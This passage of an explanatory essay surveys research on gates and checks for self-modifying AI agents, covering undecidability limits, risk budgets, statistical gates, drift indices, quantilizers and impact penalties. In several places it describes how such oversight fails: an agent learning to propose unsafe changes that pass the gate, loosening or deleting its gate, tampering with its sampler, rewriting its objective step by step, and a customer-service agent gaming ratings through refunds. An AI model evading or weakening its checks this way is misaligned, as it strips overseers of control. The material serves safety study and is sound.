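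Gumbau Mezquita then goes further and concludes that even for a system already known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next step will leave it safe, so only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. This doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the change removes its answers to all inputs except one. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so a checker that always answers "no" is right about every program known to be safe. The only difficulty is determining whether the program was safe to begin with.

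The stronger conclusion holds for some kinds of change but not others, so a lot depends on which changes the agent can make. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers 0 to question A, and the change makes it answer A with whatever it would have answered to question B. We can't infer its answer to B from the fact that it is safe today, and no algorithm can work out that answer for every program. But if an agent could only make its calculations faster without altering their results, every change would preserve its safety.

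Gumbau Mezquita argues that using a second AI system to supervise the first only moves the problem up a level, because a supervisor able to judge a general system would need to be just as general, and someone would have to check that it stayed reliable. But the proof assumes that every supervisor keeps rewriting itself. The firm could prevent its supervisor from changing, and would then know that it will be the same next year, although Rice's theorem means the supervisor still could not be right about every possible agent.

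The paper also notes that checking takes time, so unless the agent waits for the result, its new version will be acting before anyone has certified it.

### Rules that evidence cannot settle

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper with two rulebooks, one for programs to allow and one for programs to refuse. The gatekeeper must support every decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. It has to apply three rules, each as a separate problem.

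| Rule | Can evidence confirm every breach? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |

A record of a program's run can prove that it performed a forbidden action, but no finite record can prove that it never will, since it might on the next step. Leaks are harder to confirm. If a program has published a number when the secret is 1 and nothing so far when the secret is 0, it may be leaking the secret, or it may just be slower in the second case. In general, evidence can confirm that a program's visible behaviour falls into some category only if a finite record of that behaviour is enough to prove it.

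Pérez-Acle gives an example that needs no trickery. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem. Nobody knows of an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass an ordinary test, but certifying it would mean proving the conjecture.

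Any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program must leave out infinitely many safe ones. At least one of these safe programs is not much longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence. The program searches for evidence that would certify it as safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. Such evidence would therefore certify an unsafe program, which the rulebook never does, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters. Each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

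This suggests writing rules that can be checked against evidence. No general certificate can guarantee that an agent will never misuse its new objective, but evidence can settle whether the agent sends that objective to an auditor as its first action in a given run. This check doesn't show what the agent does afterwards.

### One agent is not every program

All these theorems concern checkers that must be right about every program. A question that no algorithm can answer for every program may still be easy to answer for a particular one. For example, a program that loads a number and returns it obviously obeys all three of Pérez-Acle's rules. The firm needs to judge only the changes that its one agent proposes.

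Hard cases also seem to be rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 percent performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones. A 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length.

The results were very different for programs written to defeat a particular checker. In a separate experiment, Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight checkers at each of eight time limits. The one checker that ran the program for the full time was always right. The other seven, which took shortcuts such as stopping halfway or scanning the code for the forbidden action, were wrong every time.

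A self-modifying agent probably falls between these two cases, since it doesn't pick its changes at random but may not be trying to fool anyone either. The customer-service agent that came to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings had no plan to deceive its owners. Still, an agent that keeps proposing changes until one gets through will tend to find any mistakes the gate makes. Tests on randomly chosen changes would then overstate the gate's reliability.

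### A gate that turns down good changes

The firm can have a sound gate if it gives up on completeness. The simplest sound gate rejects every change. A more useful one accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that the change is an improvement. For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements, though every change it accepts has been proven to be one.

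Engineers already use conservative checkers of this kind. The eBPF verifier inspects small programs before they run inside the core of an operating system and rejects any it cannot prove safe. Pérez-Acle points out that a checker can do its job without classifying every program, as long as it has a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

The more good changes the gate rejects, the more value is lost. In one test on very small machines, Pérez-Acle admitted only machines that contained no forbidden action anywhere, even in parts that would never run. No unsafe machine passed, but the share of safe machines that passed fell from 72 percent for machines with three states to 47 percent for those with five.

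Those rejections would cost the firm income. If all of its $100,000 expected loss came from bad changes, a sound gate would prevent that loss. But if the gate also blocked good changes worth $150,000 a year, the surplus would fall from $400,000 to $350,000. The firm might be happy to pay $50,000 a year to eliminate a possible $10 million loss, and it can decide this with ordinary arithmetic.

But a sound gate guarantees only what its definition of "safe" or "improvement" covers. In the earlier example, the objective included a battery's price but not its safety, so a gate could correctly prove that a change makes the batteries cheaper and accept it even if the new batteries could start a fire that destroys a warehouse.

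### Systems built to stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no checker can judge every possible AI system. They propose that developers instead build systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. Above all, they want the finished system to always halt.

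An ordinary neural network meets this requirement because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input and then stops. If every input is *L* bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. Rice's theorem does not apply here, since someone could in principle run the network on every input and check each output. No one could do this in practice, because even 100 bits allow about 10³⁰ inputs.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program checks each output as the network produces it and replaces any that fails with a harmless default, so nobody has to predict what the network will do. The guarantee is only as reliable as the checking program, and they acknowledge that writing this program is the main difficulty. It would be especially hard for the battery agent, whose output might be a design with a fault that shows up only after years of use.

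Agents also bring back the original problem, because they run a network in a loop that might never end. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a set number of steps. They say this makes it possible in principle to decide whether the system is aligned but does not make it aligned; the system could still do something terrible before it stops.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems. That is true, but it isn't a strong objection here because the firm only has to check its current version and each new one as it arrives.

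The time a check takes is a more serious objection. Pérez-Acle considers programs that may run for at most *T* steps. One of these runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that reaches its verdict well before the limit will be wrong about this program, so a checker that is right about every program must sometimes take roughly *T* steps. In the worst case, then, a perfect check takes about as long as running the program to its limit in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. For an agent meant to work for a year, the check could take about a year.

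### When the score rises and the agent gets worse

In practice, gates have time limits. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate with such limits can meet both guarantees in a weaker form. Their gate considers a fixed number of proposals, gives the agent a fixed time to generate each one, and tests each for at most *T* steps. It accepts the first proposal that scores higher than the current agent within that time. It never accepts a change that fails to raise the measured score, and if any proposal that arrives in time would raise it, the gate accepts one.

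The trick with *q* no longer works because the gate has to run several tests, which together take more than *T* steps. A candidate that tries to run the gate inside itself will run out of time and score zero.

But these guarantees apply only to the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. In their construction with six tasks, the measured score counts the tasks the agent gets right within the time limit, and the true score counts all the tasks it gets right, however long it takes.

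| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After change 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After change 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After change 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change speeds up one slow success and turns another into a failure. The gate's guarantee holds at every step, but the agent ends up half as good as it was. No one has tried to exploit the gate, and the candidates contain no reference to it.

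A longer test would reveal the damage, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit. They leave open how quickly things could go wrong if the agent adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

The guarantees also extend to agents that interact with an environment, but only if the agent has a finite number of possible actions and observations, a fixed number of steps and a cap on computing at each step. The gate must also be able to calculate the reward and the exact probability of everything that could happen next. A simulator can meet these conditions, but a firm whose agent deals with suppliers, customers and other people's computers doesn't know those probabilities.

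### No universal certificate, but perhaps a bound

When an agent sets itself a new objective, the gate has to check that change like any other. If the agent can adopt any objective it can write as a program, Rice's theorem applies, because whether an objective would ever lead the agent to take a forbidden action is a question about behaviour. No automatic gate can then sort all such objectives into harmful and harmless without making mistakes or leaving some undecided.

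This rules out a universal certificate, but not a bound on the harm a particular system can do. For example, a spending cap that the account itself enforces holds whatever objective the agent adopts. The firm could also forbid changes to the objective, or allow only a few that it has examined. None of these options requires a correct verdict on every program, so the theorems don't rule them out.

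The theorems are also little help in setting a price. They show that every fully general gate has some change that defeats it, but not how often an agent will propose such a change. By this standard, a gate that fails on one change in a billion is as imperfect as one that fails on every second change. An insurer would want to know the gate's failure rate and how many changes the agent will make.

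## How risk adds up over many self-made changes

Suppose the firm's gate wrongly accepts 1 percent of the unsafe changes that its battery agent proposes. The chance that at least one has got through is 63 percent after 100 unsafe proposals and more than 99 percent after 500. No program can judge every possible change correctly, so a useful gate will often have some error rate. Even a low rate becomes a serious risk if the agent keeps rewriting itself.

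The firm could make the gate stricter as the changes pile up. The trouble is that a stricter gate also rejects more good changes.

### Two sums

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, sets two conditions for a gate that an agent could go on using forever. Write δₙ for the chance that the gate accepts the *n*th proposal if it is unsafe, and *a*ₙ for the chance that it accepts the *n*th proposal if it is safe. The conditions are

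δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite (bounded risk), and

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + … is infinite (unbounded benefit).

Under the first condition, the expected number of unsafe changes that get through is finite, even if every proposal is unsafe. Under the second, an agent that keeps proposing safe changes will keep getting some accepted. A gate that rejects everything meets only the first condition. A gate with a constant error rate of 1 percent fails the first condition because 0.01 + 0.01 + … grows without limit. An error rate that shrinks as δₙ = 0.01/*n*² meets it because the sum is about 0.016.

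A stricter gate also rejects more safe changes. Suppose the gate gives each proposal a score, and that scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for unsafe changes and another centred on 1 for safe ones. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so the separation between them, Δ, is 1. If the gate accepts every score above 2.33, it lets through 1 percent of unsafe changes and 9 percent of safe ones. Raising the threshold to 4.75 lets through one in a million unsafe changes, but only 87 in a million safe ones.

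Scrivens uses a standard inequality to show that something similar happens whenever the two groups overlap:

*a*ₙ ≤ *C* × δₙᵝ, where β is between 0 and 1.

The proof uses *L*, the number of times likelier a given score is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. The average of *L* over all unsafe changes, counting rejected ones as zero, is *a*ₙ. Hölder's inequality, a general rule about averages of products, shows that this average is at most *C*δₙᵝ, where *C* depends on how large *L* tends to be but not on the gate. In the bell-curve example, we can use *C* = 2.72 and β = 2/3, so making the gate a thousand times less likely to accept an unsafe change lowers the upper limit on *a*ₙ by a factor of 100.

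With δₙ = 0.01/*n*², the inequality limits *a*ₙ to about 0.126/*n*^(4/3). These limits add up to about 0.45 over all *n*, so on average the gate will accept fewer than 0.5 safe changes, however long it runs.

Scrivens proves that no statistical gate can meet both conditions if δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*ᵖ for some *p* greater than 1. Scrivens acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover some slower schedules that also have a finite total, such as δₙ = 1/(*n* ln² *n*), starting from *n* = 2. With such a schedule, the best possible statistical gate may meet both conditions, and in the bell-curve example it does.

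### A ceiling on accepted changes

Nobody runs an agent forever, so a second result in the same paper is more useful. It covers every schedule, including the exception. Suppose the agent makes *N* proposals and the firm sets a risk budget *B*, the most that δ₁ + … + δ_N may come to. The best a gate can do is to spread the budget evenly, and the expected number of safe changes it accepts is then at most

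*U*\* = *N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ).

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For 100 proposals and a budget of 1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. Adding the separation of 1 gives −1.33, and about 9.2 percent of the curve lies below that, so *U*\* is about 9.

| Proposals | Unsafe changes the gate may accept | Safe changes it can accept | Total accepted if all are safe |
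|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0087% | 87 |

Ten thousand times as many proposals lead to only about nine times as many accepted changes. The last column assumes that every proposal is safe, while the budget assumes that every proposal is unsafe. If the firm tested one million proposals and half were unsafe, it could expect to accept about 44 safe changes and 0.5 unsafe ones.

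The budget also limits expected harm, but only if something else limits the damage from each bad change. If no bad change can cost more than $10 million, a budget of 1 keeps the expected loss to at most $10 million. The firm would need a budget of 0.01 to lower that limit to the $100,000 it had in mind, and the maximum number of changes it could accept from 10,000 proposals would then fall from 33 to fewer than one.

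### Staying close to a version known to be safe

Scrivens contrasts these gates with a verifier that accepts a change only when a calculation proves it safe. Take a robot arm whose current controller never comes within 10 centimetres of an obstacle in a list of test scenarios. Suppose someone has also proved that changing the controller's parameters by one unit can never shift the arm's path by more than 50 centimetres. Then any change smaller than 0.2 units is safe in those scenarios. In general, the verifier accepts every version within a distance

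*r* = *m*/*L*

of the one already checked, where *m* is the safety margin and *L* now stands for the sensitivity of the system's behaviour to its parameters. These versions form a ball around the checked one. The verifier never accepts an unsafe change, at least in the listed scenarios, so δₙ is always zero and there is no risk to add up.

Scrivens reports that such a verifier would accept about 500,000 changes out of a million, compared with 87 for the statistical gate. The 500,000 figure assumes an acceptance rate of 50 percent. In the paper's tests, the rates were lower, at 29 percent for a small controller and 35 percent for GPT-2, an early language model. At 29 percent, the verifier would still accept 290,000 changes out of a million.

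The GPT-2 test is less convincing than these totals make it seem. Scrivens trained 147,456 add-on weights and counted a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe by this measure. But Scrivens estimated *L* for this model by trying a sample of changes and multiplying the result by five as a safety margin, so the guarantee holds only if that estimate is high enough.

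The estimate of *L* may be too low. With that estimate, the formula gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53. Of 100 changes outside the smaller ball, eight were unsafe. If any of those eight lay within 97 units, the estimate was too low, and the larger ball would have included an unsafe change. The changes inside the smaller ball also did very little, raising perplexity by at most 0.05. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, and a model can do that well while helping someone commit fraud.

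The balls are also small. By the paper's calculation, only about two training steps fit inside one for a language model with about 7 billion parameters. To go further, an agent has to check its new version and draw another ball around it. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, did this 42 times with a model of that size. The model moved 234 times the radius of one ball, and Scrivens found no safety violations in 200 steps, though *L* was again an estimate. In the same paper, all 18 statistical gates for a small controller failed to meet the two conditions.

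Chaining balls brings back part of the original problem, because the centre of each new ball needs its own safety check. If that check sometimes passes an unsafe version, its errors add up just as the gate's did.

Scrivens concludes that safety gates should rely on verification rather than classification, but the two differ somewhat less than this suggests. The ball is also a rule that accepts some changes and rejects others. The inequality doesn't apply to it because the inequality assumes that unsafe changes turn up wherever safe ones do, and the ball contains no unsafe changes. A statistical gate that used distance from the checked version as its score would do equally well. The advantage comes from knowing *L*, and nobody yet has a practical way to calculate a useful value for large models.

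### Testing each change harder

The firm can also collect more evidence about each proposal. The ceiling of 87 depends heavily on the separation of 1. If the gate averaged 23 tests with independent errors, the separation would grow by a factor of √23, to about 4.8. The ceiling for a million proposals would then be about 517,000, slightly more than Scrivens's figure for the ball.

However, independent tests may be hard to find. In three simulated control systems, Scrivens measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09. At 0.09, the ceiling for a million proposals is between one and two accepted changes. Raising the gate's separation to 4.75 would take roughly 2,800 independent tests of each proposal.

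Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a gate that works this way. It starts with a total error budget, say 5 percent, and spends part of it on each proposal it tests. The *k*th test gets

0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)),

which is 2.5 percent for the first and about 0.8 percent for the second. The parts never add up to more than 5 percent, so there is at most a 5 percent chance that the gate ever accepts a change that fails to improve the agent's score.

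Later tests need more evidence, but not enormously more. Suppose a change raises the average score by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the firm wants a 90 percent chance of accepting it. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 2,400 test cases are enough for the first proposal and about 9,900 for the millionth. They also show that if the strength of the evidence for each change has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, much as Scrivens found. So the firm can keep both sums under control if it can keep increasing the amount of testing. But smaller gains take more cases to confirm, and an improvement of 0.01 would take a hundred times as many.

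In one simulation, an agent that accepted changes after a quick check made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 percent of runs. With the budgeted gate, none of 2,000 runs included such a change, though the gate used about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that tested each change at the 5 percent level did just as well with fewer evaluations, so the simulation doesn't show that the lifetime budget was needed.

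A lifetime guarantee can also stop almost all progress. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several gates on agents that rewrote their own instructions, memory and workflow while answering questions or writing code. Each gate was tested on 900 proposals. One version of Wu and colleagues' gate accepted three, and another accepted none. A "greedy" gate, which accepted any change that raised the test score, accepted many more, but on average 46 percent of the changes it accepted were not real improvements.

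Gao and colleagues' own gate limits the share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of ever accepting one. It reduced the 46 percent to 2.8 percent, and its agents ended with slightly higher scores on average than the greedy gate's.

This looks like a sensible compromise for a firm that cares about average performance. It is much less suitable for preventing a disaster, because a limit on the share of bad changes allows their number to grow with the number of good ones. At 2.8 percent, an agent with 1,000 accepted changes has made 28 bad ones, and one may be enough to destroy the codebase. The formal guarantee is also looser than the results. With the experiment's settings, it is only that, on average, no more than 30 percent of accepted changes will lower the true score by 10 points or more. Five changes that each lower the score by 9 points would not count toward that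 limit, although together they would lower it by 45. Wu and colleagues note that people who study updates to medical software call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

### When test results stop meaning anything

All of these gates use test results to predict how the agent will do on new cases. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when self-modification makes those predictions unreliable.

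Their main example is a learner that sorts points on a line into two groups. It might use one measurement between −1 and 1 to predict which batteries will fail. The learner computes a polynomial of that measurement and predicts failure when the result is positive. A polynomial of degree 1 can only split the line in two, because it changes sign at most once. A polynomial of degree 9 can change sign up to nine times, which is enough to match any labels on ten batteries, even labels assigned by coin flip. A perfect score on those ten would therefore be no evidence that the learner can predict whether an eleventh will fail.

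Statisticians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree *d* on a line, it is *d* + 1. Raising the degree never worsens the fit to existing data and often improves it. A learner that evaluates its changes by that fit may keep raising the degree because each increase looks like progress.

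Wang and colleagues prove that a learning guarantee still holds after an agent modifies itself if and only if the VC dimension of all the rules the agent can reach, taken together, stays below some fixed number. The guarantee is that, with enough data, the agent will do almost as well on new cases as the best rule available to it, whatever process generates the data. The rules it can reach are those in every version of itself that its way of choosing changes could lead to. Limiting each version separately is not enough. A version that contains a single fixed rule has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can turn into any such version can still match any data.

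The "only if" half of the theorem only means that an agent with no such limit loses the guarantee that learning will work whatever the data look like. The agent may still learn well in practice, as many very large neural networks do. The theorem also concerns accuracy rather than harm, and an agent that has learned very accurately how to break into a computer can still do damage.

Their remedy is a gate with two parts, and a change has to pass both:

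- **Validation.** The new version must beat the old one on separate test data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest error the test is likely to make and τ is the improvement the firm insists on.
- **Capacity.** The new version must stay within a family of rules that somebody fixed before looking at the test data, with a VC dimension no higher than a limit suited to the amount of data.

If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, a version with a 20 percent error rate on the test can be replaced only by one with a rate of 15 percent or less. In the worst case, the test understates the new version's error by 2 points and overstates the old one's by 2, so the real improvement is 1 point. With high probability, every accepted change improves the system by at least that much, however many changes there are, because ε limits the test's error for all versions in the family at once.

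The agent must therefore eventually stop changing itself. If it starts with a 20 percent error rate and no rule in the family does better than 5 percent, it can make at most 15 accepted changes. This gate fails Scrivens's second condition because it doesn't accept changes forever. That seems to be a weakness in the condition, since 15 real improvements may be all the firm could ever get on this task, and the number of accepted changes is a poor measure of benefit. Scrivens does allow, however, that a statistical gate may be good enough for 100 proposals or fewer.

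The two-part gate works only if the agent cannot rewrite it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue in a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), that a gate the agent can loosen or delete is just another thing for it to optimise. They also worry about agents that keep performing well but gradually stop responding to correction. Their evidence for this is slight. In a small simulation, the same corrective training improved accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in a learner whose earlier training had a limit, and by 0.44 in one whose training had gone on longer. Both figures varied by more than 0.3 points.

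### When the objective changes too

The guarantees assume that the agent faces the same kind of data throughout, that "better" or "safe" keeps its meaning, and that it makes sense to judge changes one at a time. A new objective could make all three assumptions false.

If the battery agent decides to trade electricity instead, its old test data will be of little use for predicting its new mistakes. It will also propose different kinds of changes, so the gate's past error rate may be a poor guide to its future one. Scrivens extends the inequality to changing distributions, but only if safe and unsafe changes never become too easy to tell apart. The danger for the firm is that they become too hard to tell apart, because an agent that learns what the gate looks for may start to propose unsafe changes that score as well as safe ones. The separation is then zero, and the gate accepts both equally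 often.

The meaning of "better" can also change. Suppose the agent scores a battery by adding its cheapness to its safety, and its current design has 7 of each. It then rewrites its objective so that cheapness counts double. A design with a cheapness of 9 and a safety of 4 now scores 22, against 21 for the old one, so the gate accepts it. Next, the agent raises the weight on cheapness from two to five. A design with a cheapness of 10 and a safety of 0 scores 50, against 49 for the current one, so the gate accepts that too. Each new design was better by the standard used to judge it, but by the original standard the score fell from 14 to 13 to 10.

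Wu and colleagues guard against this by requiring a fixed standard that the agent cannot edit, and a new argument whenever anyone changes it. A standard that belongs to the firm can still apply after the agent's objective changes. For example, "Never alter the customer database" means the same thing under any objective. But the firm wrote its list of forbidden actions with batteries in mind, and may have left out ways an electricity trader can do damage.

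Judging changes one at a time is risky even when the objective stays fixed. One change might let the agent read confidential contracts, and another might let it post on a public website. Either may be harmless alone, but together they allow it to leak the contracts. Wang and colleagues make the same point about capacity: edits that each seem harmless can combine into a system with unlimited capacity. The remedy is to judge the whole agent that would result from each change. Keeping the agent within a ball around the original version does this automatically, because it limits the agent's total distance from the original.

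Approvals that were correct when the firm gave them can also become unsafe when the agent adopts a new objective. Access to the contracts may have been safe while the agent's only goal was to compare the prices of battery materials. If it later adopts a goal that the contracts would help with, the same access becomes dangerous without any new permission passing through the gate.

The ball measures changes in weights and misses other changes. The customer-service agent changed only through its notes, so a verifier that checked only weights would have placed it at the exact centre of the ball.

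### An attempt to measure drift

If an objective can shift without anyone approving the change, the firm would at least like to notice. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index for this purpose. It compares a system's current answer with its first one and combines four measurements:

The formula adds four changes, weighted 0.38 for meaning, 0.29 for the overall distribution of answers, 0.21 for format, and 0.12 for vocabulary.

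They chose the weights, and a warning threshold of 0.44, from a trial on 18 tasks in which people had labelled the answers that had drifted. They then had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds each. The system stopped early if drift crossed the threshold, if it broke too many of its rules, or if it was no longer improving.

| Type of task | Improvement in quality | Average drift | Rule violations |
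|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Answering truthfully | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the violations were fabrications, and most of the rest were overconfident claims. The truthfulness tasks had by far the most violations but only slightly more drift than the other tasks, so a firm that watched only the index would have seen little difference between the two groups.

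Average drift stayed below the threshold in all three groups, but the stopping rule helped keep it there. Sahoo and colleagues did not run a comparison without the safeguards, so the results don't show how much the safeguards achieved. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks on which the model stabilized, 27.5 percent in one place and 91.5 percent in another.

A more basic problem is that the index measures changes in answers, not in goals. A model that corrects a wrong answer has drifted by this measure, even if its goal was always to answer correctly. A model that acquires a new goal may keep giving the same answers until it has a chance to act on that goal. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed to evade the index might succeed, and that the index is of little use if the starting point was already bad. The CoinRun agent came out of training with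 the wrong objective, so a comparison with its earlier behaviour would have shown no drift.

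## Limiting effects whatever the goal turns out to be

If the firm cannot tell when its agent's goal has shifted, it could try to limit what the agent does whatever its goal is. It might restrict which actions the agent can pick, penalize it for side effects, block actions that look dangerous, or cap the money, time and access it gets. None of these methods requires a list of the agent's possible goals, but each requires people to specify something else, such as what counts as a safe action.

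### Choosing from what a person might do

A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the better options a trusted person might have chosen. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The method needs a base distribution, which gives the probability that the trusted person would take each action. The agent then does the following:

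1. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its objective.
2. It keeps the best-ranked actions, up to a fraction *q* of the total base probability.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With *q* = 0.01, the battery agent could generate 10,000 plans that the firm's engineers might plausibly write, keep the 100 it rates highest, and carry out one of them at random.

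This limits expected cost. Write *p*(*a*) for the base probability of action *a* and *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Dropping the lower-ranked actions and rescaling the rest makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the cost of an action, and no cost is negative, then

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

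If the engineers' own plans cause $100 of accidental damage on average, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes at most $100/0.01 = $10,000 of damage on average.

Suppose the $100 comes entirely from one plan in 100,000, which would destroy the codebase and cost $10 million. An agent that had come to want the codebase destroyed would rank this plan first, and would certainly pick it if it chose its top-ranked plan. As a quantilizer, it would pick that plan one time in 1,000, for an expected cost of exactly $10,000.

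The proof doesn't depend on the objective, which only determines the ranking. The limit therefore holds even for an objective that the agent set for itself and nobody anticipated. But it limits only the expected loss, so the firm can still lose the full $10 million.

Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee does better on the agent's objective. A rule that made any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution would exceed the limit if that action were the only harmful one.

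The same inequality also applies to good plans. If an engineer would think of the breakthrough battery design one time in a million, the quantilizer will choose it at most one time in 10,000. To choose it reliably, the agent would need a *q* of about one in a million, and the limit on expected cost would then be $100 million. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, is pessimistic about limiting the amount of optimisation for this reason. It argues that the restriction would weaken an agent's planning in general and reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

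### Where the hundredfold limit fails

The $10,000 limit applies to one choice. If the agent makes a new choice on each of 250 working days and the costs simply add up, the limit for the year is $2.5 million.

The risk is much greater when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Say the firm loses its backups only if someone changes five particular settings on five different days, and an engineer has a 1 percent chance of making each change. The engineer would make all five about once in 10 billion tries. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that ranked each change first would make all five with certainty. The firm can restore the hundredfold limit by having the agent quantilize over plans for the whole year, but it would then need to know how likely its engineers are to produce each year-long plan.

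A second weakness is that a quantilizer can't do anything truly new, because it never takes actions outside its base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows why this restriction matters, since a strategy that takes even one action the demonstrators never take can have unlimited hidden losses. If the battery agent decided to trade electricity, its base distribution of battery plans would contain no trades. The firm could build a new base distribution from the behaviour of electricity traders, but it would have to work out how much damage traders do.

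The base cost also has to count losses without subtracting gains. Suppose half of the engineers' plans have an unnoticed effect that costs the firm $1 million, and the other half have one that earns it $1 million. The average effect is zero, but an agent could rank the losing plans highest and lose $1 million every time. Counting only the losses gives a base cost of $500,000 and a limit of $50 million, which is too high to be useful. Carey proves that the guarantee no longer holds if the hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large.

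The agent may also be able to alter its own sampler. The proof covers any action the sampler returns, but if that action lowers *q*, the cost limit is higher for the next choice. If an engineer would tamper with the sampler one time in 100,000, the agent might do so up to one time in 1,000, and it gets another chance with every choice.

MIRI similarly argues that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its decisions to an unrestricted optimiser if doing so is very rare in the base distribution. This is less reassuring when the base distribution comes from people who start optimisation programs every day, such as battery engineers, than when it comes from accountants.

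Carey tested quantilizers on three simple video games in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned its score for leaning forward, and a conventional learner leaned and fell over. Quantilizers trained on the best-scoring human games did better than the conventional learner in all three cases. Compared with plain imitation of all the human games, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. The pinball data contained 380 games, so the best tenth was 38, which may have been too few to learn from.

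### Charging the agent for its impact

Instead of restricting the agent's choices to familiar ones, the firm could let it choose freely but penalise it for changing the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI system the utility function

*U* = *u* − μ*R*,

where *u* is its ordinary objective, *R* measures its impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. They want *u* to have a maximum, so that no gain can be big enough to justify an enormous impact.

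Suppose *u* always lies between 0 and 1, and the agent can do nothing, which scores 0 on both *u* and *R*. A plan with an impact *R* above 1/μ would then score below zero, so the agent would rather do nothing. The same limit holds for any objective scored between 0 and 1, including one the agent chose, as long as it replaces only *u* and leaves the penalty unchanged.

The hard part is defining *R*. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI system is switched on with the world in which it never was. They describe each world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. An agent that took over the world would presumably disturb many of these. One of their formulas is

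*R* = the maximum, over all combinations of facts *v*, of |*P*(*v* | on) − *P*(*v* | off)|.

Impact measures use probabilities because small actions can have large effects by chance. If the system makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter who then decides a close election, it has changed history, but this shouldn't count as high impact because nobody could have predicted which way.

Taken literally, this formula can understate an AI system's effect. Suppose there are a million equally likely futures without the system and a completely different million, also equally likely, with it. *R* is then only one in a million, because no single future's probability has changed by more than that. Using half the sum of the absolute differences would fix this by making *R* equal 1.

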